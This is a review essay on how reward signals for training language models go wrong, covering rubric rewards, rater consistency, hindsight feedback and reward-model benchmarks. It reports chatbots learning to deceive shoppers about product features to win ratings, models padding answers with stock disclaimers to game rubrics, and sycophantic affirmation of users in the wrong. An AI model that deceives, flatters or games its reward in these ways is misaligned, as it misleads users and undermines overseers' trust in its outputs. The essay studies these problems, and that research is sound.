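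Even with a better checker, the trained model's answers often won only when the panel used the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model trained with the stronger checker to the original model, with and without the rubric. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when it used the rubric and the original model's answer when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored a point higher than the original's for completeness, but nearly a point lower for factual correctness and almost three points lower for conciseness. Average length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

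The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something in the response, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The largest rise, from 26% to 60%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence is often enough to satisfy.

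This also makes the HealthBench gain harder to interpret, because 76% of that rubric's weight rewards inclusion as well. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's HealthBench answers slightly worse overall than the original's. But the judges weren't neutral either, because they were instructed to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. They were also all language models. People who can't check medical claims might side with the rubric, since Chatbot Arena's voters tended to favour longer answers.

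Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weights and the length as a correlation. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that changes how the reward uses the rubric. Lamparth and colleagues found that a simple penalty on length risks replacing one bias with another, so Ryu and colleagues instead check what each sentence contributes. Recall is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer covers. Precision is the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so if ten sentences address a criterion about the kidneys, each gets a tenth. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary.

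The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of the two measures. With equal weights, this is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the ibuprofen example, the long answer covers all four desirable criteria, so its recall is 1. If 6 of its 30 sentences are correct and necessary, its precision is 0.2 and its reward is 0.33. The short answer has a recall of 12/18. If 4 of its 5 sentences are correct and necessary, its precision is 0.8 and its reward is 0.73.

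A Qwen model trained on coverage alone beat its starting model in 10.6% of comparisons on medical prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Adding precision to the reward raised this to 68.0%, and the answers covered about as many criteria in well under half the length. On HealthBench, it raised the win rate from 22.1% to 74.1%. The judge used the same instructions as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, so these figures also depend on its tendency to penalize padding.

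The rubric's completeness matters more when the reward measures precision. A useful sentence that the rubric doesn't list has no effect on the score when the reward measures only coverage, but lowers it under the new reward. For example, an answer that asked the man whether he also takes a diuretic, which would make ibuprofen riskier for his kidneys, would lose marks unless the rubric's author had included that question.

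## Whether raters repeat their judgments

Researchers can test whether a rater's verdict lasts, without asking for her reasons, by showing her the same two responses again. If she has learned nothing new but picks the other response, her first verdict did not express lasting approval. A rater who switches after learning that an answer was wrong is a different case, because she has a reason to change her mind.

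### Agreement with oneself and with others

Test-retest reliability measures how often a person gives the same judgment when asked the same question again later. Inter-rater agreement, which researchers report far more often, compares different people's judgments of the same item.

Suppose raters choose response A over response B 73% of the time. Perhaps 73% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, so every rater would repeat their judgment if asked again. Or each rater might pick A 73% of the time, and would then repeat their judgment 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). In both cases, two raters drawn at random agree 61% of the time, and the reward model learns the same one-point reward gap between A and B. Only asking the same raters again can distinguish the two cases. A developer could give different answers to different groups of raters only in the first case.

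Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were, then repeated some ratings after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. None of the 72 repeated ratings changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But agreement between annotators ranged from only 0.33 to 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

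Raters can also agree more with each other than with their own earlier judgments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the same texts twice for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. Perhaps both had come to read the scale the same way by the second round. Neither study measured which responses people preferred.

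Such retests are rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computational linguistics, in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported one. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before retesting. After an hour the rater may remember her answer, and after a year her circumstances may have changed. The retest can also introduce new errors, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) lists carelessness, distraction and the lower standards of tired annotators as causes.

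### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have studied unstable answers for sixty years. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their findings to raters. It starts with Philip Converse's 1964 report that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and later work suggests that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the results greatly.

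Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995, which is that people often have relevant considerations in mind but form a preference only when asked, using whichever considerations stand out. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher number when they rate the two separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four categories.

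| Category | Where the response comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Very different answers to identical items | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot | Answers that shift with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
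| Measurement artifact | The rater is confused or inattentive, or the task is faulty | Illogical answers, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps a vague one | Similar answers across time and wording | Train on it |

To tell the categories apart, they propose repeating items, rewording them, swapping the order of the two responses, and checking whether a rater takes a coherent position across related items. The tests detect different faults. For example, a rater who always picks the response on the left will pass a repetition test if the layout stays the same, but will reverse every verdict when the responses are swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues treat two scores on a 100-point scale as conflicting if they are at least 15 points apart.

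### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues take their first evidence from PRISM, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people converse with chatbots and rate the replies on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had given conflicting scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points.

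They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The last was a genuine but unsettled preference.

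All 44 cases had to contain a large gap, so the 57% is the share of inconsistent cases that were non-attitudes. It doesn't measure how often raters are inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues had checked less selectively, looking at every case where one person scored identical replies to an opening prompt. There were coincidentally 44 of these too. Half of the gaps were one point or less, and the mean gap was 5.8 points. When different people scored the same reply, their scores were 35 points apart on average.

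Nearly all of the identical replies in that check came from closely related models answering the same message, so it shows how precisely people use a slider but is little evidence of whether their judgments last. The inconsistent cases may have the same problem, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model together, and these could be identical. In one case, a user thanked the chatbot for its advice and scored the same reply about investing at both 100 and 50. It seems more likely that the user saw two copies on one screen than that the same exchange happened twice. Different scores for identical replies on one screen are still unreliable, but they aren't evidence of a change over time. Several of the published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider might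 record if it started in the middle.

The paper's higher estimate of inconsistency is harder to accept. The paper reports that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a pool of more than 40,000 pairs with matching prompts. PRISM participants seldom typed the same thing twice, so most of these pairs were probably different replies to one prompt. People should score such replies differently when one is better than the other.

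The classification also rests on interpretation. The researchers judged what kind of content each case involved, how good the reply was, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and took this pattern as support for their categories. But one of their main grounds for calling something a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about it, so the pattern partly results from how they classified the cases. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. Their argument is mainly about judgments of value, but only four of the 44 cases involved ethical, political or moral content.

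### Ratings of harm

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording by comparing prompts with similar meanings. In three pairs that they considered equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

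The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for the reactor pair. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that decision is debatable for the reactor pair. The second reactor prompt mentions maximizing power output, which may have sounded more like ordinary engineering. Annotators rated it 15 points lower on average, and some of them may have been responding to a difference in meaning.

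The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency. For each annotator, the researchers measured how much her ratings varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of her ratings. If she gives 90 to a request for a stranger's home address and 10 to a question about how schools store grades, her inconsistency score rises, even though the distinction is sensible. An annotator who gave every privacy question 60 would look perfectly consistent. The measure may therefore count people as inconsistent for judging each request instead of its topic.

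Both numbers also need adjusting. The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The flipped labels come from a simulation in which five annotators at a time voted on each prompt. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels (11%) changed when the voters came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The published figure appears to add the two, since together they make 28 labels, or 18.7%.

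Even 11% would matter for a safety filter. But two random groups of five voters will often split differently on a borderline prompt, and the simulation didn't include a randomly chosen half of the annotators for comparison. The simulation shows that labels on such prompts depend on who votes, but not that unstable preferences are the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

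### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of preferences between chatbot responses. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
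|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

After three days, participants did not repeat about a third of their verdicts, although they were judging answers to their own questions. Some of these changes may not have been full reversals, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat.

Raters repeated strong preferences more often, as one would expect, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six if strength made no difference. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people and judgments by the same person are likely to be similar. The researchers also chose pairs in which the personal details substantially changed the answer. People may be more consistent when one answer is plainly wrong, or less consistent when two answers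 are almost the same.

The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" verdicts for their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them correctly. If we ignore ties, we can use the retest to estimate roughly how much higher that could go. If people always make the same choice on some pairs and flip a coin on the rest, a repeat rate of 73.9% means that no model could predict more than 73.9% of verdicts. If they instead waver equally on every pair, a model that always predicted their usual choice would be right about 85% of the time. The reward model may therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below its limit.

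### When random variation averages out

A defender of current practice can accept all this and still argue that reward models don't need consistent raters. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a reward gap of 1.1 points. A wins the majority of five such independent judgments about 90% of the time, and more judgments make the result more certain. Pure guesses also do little harm, since they split evenly and pull the gap toward zero. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a 75% preference can be defensible when choices vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently.

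Averaging fails when the variation in raters' judgments depends on something the model shouldn't learn. Randomising the order of responses cancels a bias toward the one on the left, but not a bias toward confident wording, which stays with the response wherever it appears on the screen. If raters choose confident answers when they are tired and accurate ones when they are alert, averaging their verdicts produces a reward for both confidence and accuracy.

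Guessing can also distort the result when it affects some properties more than others. In an invented example, raters choose the tidier of two equally accurate answers 90% of the time. When two equally tidy answers differ in accuracy, half the raters check the facts and choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, while the other half guess. The accurate answer then wins 70% of the time. The reward model learns to score the tidier answer 2.2 points higher but the accurate answer only 0.85 points higher, even though the raters who checked cared as much about accuracy as about tidiness. Collecting more judgments in the same way would not correct this difference.

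More elaborate models of rater error could estimate how reliable each person is or how difficult each item is, but developers who never repeat an item have little data for estimating either. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a single noise parameter would merge responses that have no preference behind them with responses that depend on wording, and that the two need different treatment. They suggest making 5–8% of each annotator's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

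### Steady for the wrong reason

Raters can repeat their judgments consistently and still have poor reasons for them. A rater who always judges by length and confidence, as the one in the ibuprofen example might, would give the same verdicts when retested. A reward model could also predict her verdicts more easily than those of a pharmacist who hesitates over close cases. Selecting raters for consistency alone could therefore favour those who use a simple cue.

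Consistent raters can also interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may apply their own interpretation consistently for months, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and checking statistically whether groups interpret the same item differently.

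## Whether approval survives the consequences

A hindsight rating is one that someone gives after seeing what followed from an output, whereas raters in a retest see the same two responses again and learn nothing new. People who act on an assistant's advice usually learn something from the result, such as whether they like the television they bought. In experiments where the outcome plainly shows that the advice was wrong, approval drops sharply. When users get no such evidence, their approval has lasted for weeks, even for advice that may harm them.

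### Why immediate ratings reward rosy forecasts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates advice right after reading it has to predict the outcome, and the advice itself affects her prediction. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making her prediction more optimistic, even if the outcome stays the same or gets worse.

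The main example is an online shop. The chatbot has access to the features of three products, and the customer needs one particular feature at the lowest price. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If she buys a product with the feature, her utility is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price she paid.

One customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. Suppose half of the televisions with unspecified resolution have 8K. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know whether B does, she buys C and expects a utility of about 0.85, the average of 1 if B lacks 8K and 0.70 if B has it and would have been the cheaper choice. If the chatbot claims that B has 8K and she is 95% sure it does, she buys B and expects 0.95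 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. Making the claim gets the chatbot a better immediate rating, although buying B is actually worth 0 on average.

In general, if U(s) is the customer's utility when the true situation is s, the two kinds of rating are

foresight value = sum over s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = sum over s of p(s) × U(s).

Here b(s) is the probability she gives to s after the conversation, and p(s) is a probability that the conversation has not influenced. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing b. This incentive arises because raters can't see the future. Lang and colleagues found a similar incentive when raters can't see everything that has already happened.

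Waiting for real consequences is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what the customer does and what follows, and show the result to the rater before she gives her rating. They can leave the chatbot's words out of the prompt used to predict the outcome, so those words can't make the prediction too optimistic.

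They argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. That seems right about misleading claims, but the mistakes can still affect which advice raters approve of. If a simulator wrongly predicted that ibuprofen is harmless with lisinopril, raters who saw its predictions would approve of advice to take ibuprofen, and training would reinforce that advice.

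### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues used no human verdicts in training. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. The procedure had four steps:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. In each shop, it buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. In the hindsight version only, it learns how the purchase turned out, such as whether the television has 8K.
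4. It chooses the shop whose service it found more satisfactory.

The researchers collected 11,000 of these verdicts for each task and used them to train two smaller Llama models. They trained some versions by reinforcement learning against a reward model and others by direct preference optimization. The table gives results for the older model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

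| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

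No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. Satisfaction rose steadily during training on immediate feedback, while true utility fell. The same divergence appeared in two other tasks, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

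Hindsight made the results much better, but a customer who walks out of the shop scores 0, so 0.18 is still only a small improvement on having no chatbot. In these runs, the customer learned about the product it had bought but not about the others, and the model could exploit this. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both option A ($950) and option B ($770) had. The hindsight-trained model said that only A had them, so the customer paid $180 too much and had no way of finding out. A version with full information about the options avoids this problem, but real buyers seldom learn how a product they didn't choose would have turned out.

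The effects also spread beyond shopping. On HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up content, training on immediate feedback lowered Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50, while accuracy after hindsight training was 0.58. Both kinds of training used only shopping conversations, so rewarding overly positive sales talk seems to have made the model somewhat less reliable in general.

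### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained models on 200 people, 100 per model. They gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and let them ask the chatbot about features and prices. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

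| Model trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The most worrying result is that people's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, even though one gave much worse advice. A developer who compared them by those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. With the model trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases turned out. With the other model they did, presumably because a truthful chatbot gives customers better information to judge by.

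This is good evidence that approval can depend on a false forecast and fall sharply once people learn the truth. It is weaker evidence about whether approval survives real consequences. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, and nobody spent their own money or had to live with the television. Participants learned one decisive fact, so their second rating is close to the informed approval described in an earlier section. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies the models had written in advance.

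### What simulation cannot show

Liang and colleagues tested whether simulated raters behave like people, which is a separate question from whether simulated outcomes are realistic. They had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The simulated rater agreed with the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Agreement on all ten pairs is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still get all ten right about once in nine attempts. A majority vote also hides how much the 30 people disagreed, which matters because a reward model has to learn from individual raters.

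Consequences are unusually easy to simulate in a shop, because a table lists each product's features and a purchase either meets the requirement or doesn't. No such table exists for advice about leaving a job. A simulator can supply only consequences that a language model already predicts, so it can't reveal that a popular piece of advice works badly. It also can't show how a person will feel about an outcome after living with it.

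The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that as raters see more of the consequences, their judgments come closer to those they would make after seeing all of them. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less than the step before. The comparison between two outputs could be off by up to 9 points if the rater sees only the first step, about 1.1 if she sees 20 more, and 0.05 if she sees 50 more. The guarantee is much less reassuring when harm takes years to appear. It also depends on the rater valuing what she sees correctly, apart from random errors, which is doubtful for advice about her own conduct.

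### Approval of being told you are right

Someone who asks whether she was right to shout at her sister can't check the answer the way a buyer can check whether a television has 8K, and she may prefer an answer that takes her side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots give such answers and how they affect people.

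One study compared 11 models with human judgments on three sets of prompts. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong, and the community had decided that they were, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature.

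The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be the average of the three results in percentage points, since the researchers measured each model's difference from the human rate. The rates exclude responses that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For harmful acts, the typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of 6,560 statements, so clear endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies.

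The experiments had 2,405 participants. About two thirds imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The other 800 recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone answered questions on seven-point scales straight afterwards.

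| Effect of the affirming response, in points | Imagined conflict (two studies) | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.6 to +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.0 to −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.6 to +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.6 to +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.8 to +1.0 | +0.6 |

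In the live chats, willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%, and intention to return to the chatbot rose by 13%. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them rate it lower but didn't reduce its effect on them. Many participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or honest, so they may have approved of it because they wrongly believed it was.

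A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favour affirmation. But Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants later whether they still approved of the responses, or find out whether anyone in the live chats made up with the other person. Some of those participants may also have been right about their conflict, in which case their greater confidence wasn't a mistake.

The comparison also had no neutral response. The researchers found that people often read neutral replies as mild endorsement, so they compared affirmation with disapproval. Some of the difference may therefore arise because criticism made people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation some support. In its experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming chatbot didn't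 make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so the results don't contradict each other.

### Trials that last for days or weeks

In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

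Throughout the trial, people with the affirming chatbot found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. This advantage didn't shrink over time, as it should have if people gradually saw through the affirmation. They even felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

By the end, they were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers' explanation is that the chatbot came to seem almost as understanding as friends and family, which made them seem less satisfying by comparison. The effect is small and comes from a measure registered as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, users would be unlikely to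 blame the chatbot, and it would not lower the chatbot's ratings.

Some people want an adviser other than an affirming one once they have tried the alternatives. In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The affirming one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with 33% for an even split. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. Most people therefore still preferred the affirming chatbot after trying the others, but a large minority did not, and a reward model fitted to the pooled choices would favor the majority's preference.

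A change in ratings over time can also have little to do with the quality of the advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some people, the chatbot used personal information from a survey or earlier conversations, and for others it started afresh each day. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed over the week, but mostly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. A developer would therefore need a comparison group to tell whether a shift in ratings over a user's first week came from a new feature or from users getting used to the product.

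Akbulut and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. In a 2025 study by Luettgau and others, people who had 20-minute conversations with an AI system later said they had followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Kirk and others, in a 2025 trial separate from the PRISM dataset, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and found some effects on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to past conversations made people see it more as a friend than as a tool, but did not affect how appealing they found it or their social and emotional health.

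People's reports of following advice also need checking against what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. So approval of an adviser is a poor guide to its influence, and a user who says that advice served her well may have acted the same way without it.

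### Asking again when something has happened

None of these trials had people rate an answer again after acting on it in their own lives. BITE, the browser tool from *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, does this. When someone finishes a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether it belongs to one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as shopping, travel or homework. If it does, the tool prompts the user for ratings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust.

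BITE then looks for a related email in the user's Gmail account. It scores an email by dividing the number of different words it shares with the conversation by the number that appear in either. If the score is above 0.5, BITE displays the old conversation and asks for new ratings. This rule will miss many consequences. A booking confirmation with 100 different words can't score above 0.25 against a conversation with 400, even if the conversation contains every word in it. A matching email also doesn't show that the user followed the advice.

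Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested the tool with eight people for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, an average of 44 hours later.

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

About four in five of the changes were for the worse, counting higher harmfulness ratings as worse. But only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five qualities tested, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Eight people are also too few to represent users in general, and 69% of the conversations were about homework.

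The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then lowered her rating because one of them told her the policy no longer existed. Another raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject. Both had better grounds for their later ratings than for their first.

The method has had a small trial as a way of collecting judgments. Nobody has yet trained a model on its data, and the researchers don't claim that doing so would produce a better model.

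### Reading a later verdict

People who give a second rating may differ from those who don't. In the BITE trial, 111 of the 182 conversations never got a second rating. Suppose that 60 of 100 users are glad they took some advice and 40 are sorry. If half of the glad users answer a follow-up question but only a fifth of the sorry ones do, the developer hears from 30 satisfied users and 8 dissatisfied ones, and approval appears to be 79% instead of 60%. Disappointed users of a commercial assistant may stop using it, so follow-up ratings could easily overstate approval.

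Randomised trials have the same problem if more people drop out of one group than another. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, so their results cover only people who completed all five. Researchers can at least calculate the range of possible approval rates. If half of users respond and 80% of those approve, the true approval rate is between 40% and 90%.

Luck is easier to correct for when outcomes are common. Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and bad advice 50%. One user's experience reveals little about which advice is better, but across thousands of users the good advice will get more approval. Rare harms are harder to detect. If a medical answer seriously injures one person in a thousand, the other 999 will have no complaint, and the reward model will be trained on almost unanimous approval. Simulation has an advantage here because a developer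 can show the rater the whole range of plausible outcomes, including the rare injury, instead of only the one that a user happened to get.

Memory also affects the second verdict. A user may have forgotten what she asked, or which parts of the answer she followed. BITE displays the original conversation for this reason, and participants said that records of the pages they had visited also helped them reconstruct what they had done. These reminders don't prevent hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it has happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether their participants had become better judges or were only showing this bias. Comparing the ratings with a record of how well the task went would help distinguish the two.

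The hardest case is advice that changes the standard by which the user later judges it. If a chatbot persuades a woman that she was right to shout at her sister, she may still think so a month later. If the sister stops calling, she may take this as further proof that the sister was at fault, and think even better of the advice. Carroll and colleagues' theory of influenceable preferences predicts that training on judgments users give later can reward this kind of persuasion. Measuring approval can also change the standard. One BITE participant said that the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and that she now took its praise less seriously.

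Researchers could test whether users' standards had changed by having users of an affirming chatbot and users of a neutral one rate the same conversations between other people and a chatbot after a month. If the first group had become more favourable to affirmation in general, their approval of their own chatbot would be weaker evidence that its advice was good. Researchers could also ask people who never spoke to the chatbot, starting with the sister.

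## Tests of what reward models respond to

Even if raters have good reasons for their verdicts and stick to them, a reward model trained on those verdicts can learn something other than the reasons. It can do this and still predict the verdicts accurately, so researchers have to experiment on the model to find out what it has learned. This is easier than experimenting on people because a reward model can score thousands of edited answers quickly.

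### What benchmark accuracy predicts

RewardBench 2, the successor to the test that Nvidia used for its models, checks whether a reward model scores better responses above worse ones in chat, reasoning and safety. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the benchmark's public ranking. The tested models averaged 70.1%, and the top five models in the ranking were within about 5 points of one another.

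Developers use these scores to predict how good an assistant training will produce. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked such predictions against real training runs. They measured reward models with 12 metrics in 12 domains. Seven domains used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, sorted into categories such as math and hard prompts. The other five used questions with checkable answers, with 32 responses per question from the same language model. The metrics included plain accuracy and how often the top-scoring response of the 32 was correct.

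Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response the reward model scored highest, as the winner, with a randomly chosen response, as the loser. They trained each copy on its pairs with direct preference optimization and put it on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

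A reward model's accuracy on human votes best predicted the popularity of the model trained with it, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to as much as 0.80 when accuracy was measured in the reward model's weaker categories, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots barely predicted popularity. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with popularity among these strong reward models.

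The most popular copy scored 38 points higher than the original Llama on the Arena's scale, enough to win about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, while one of the better copies was trained with a 7-billion-parameter one.

With only nine training runs, the correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many metrics makes its correlation look higher than it is. The study also used only direct preference optimization, which exploits a reward model's errors less than reinforcement learning can.

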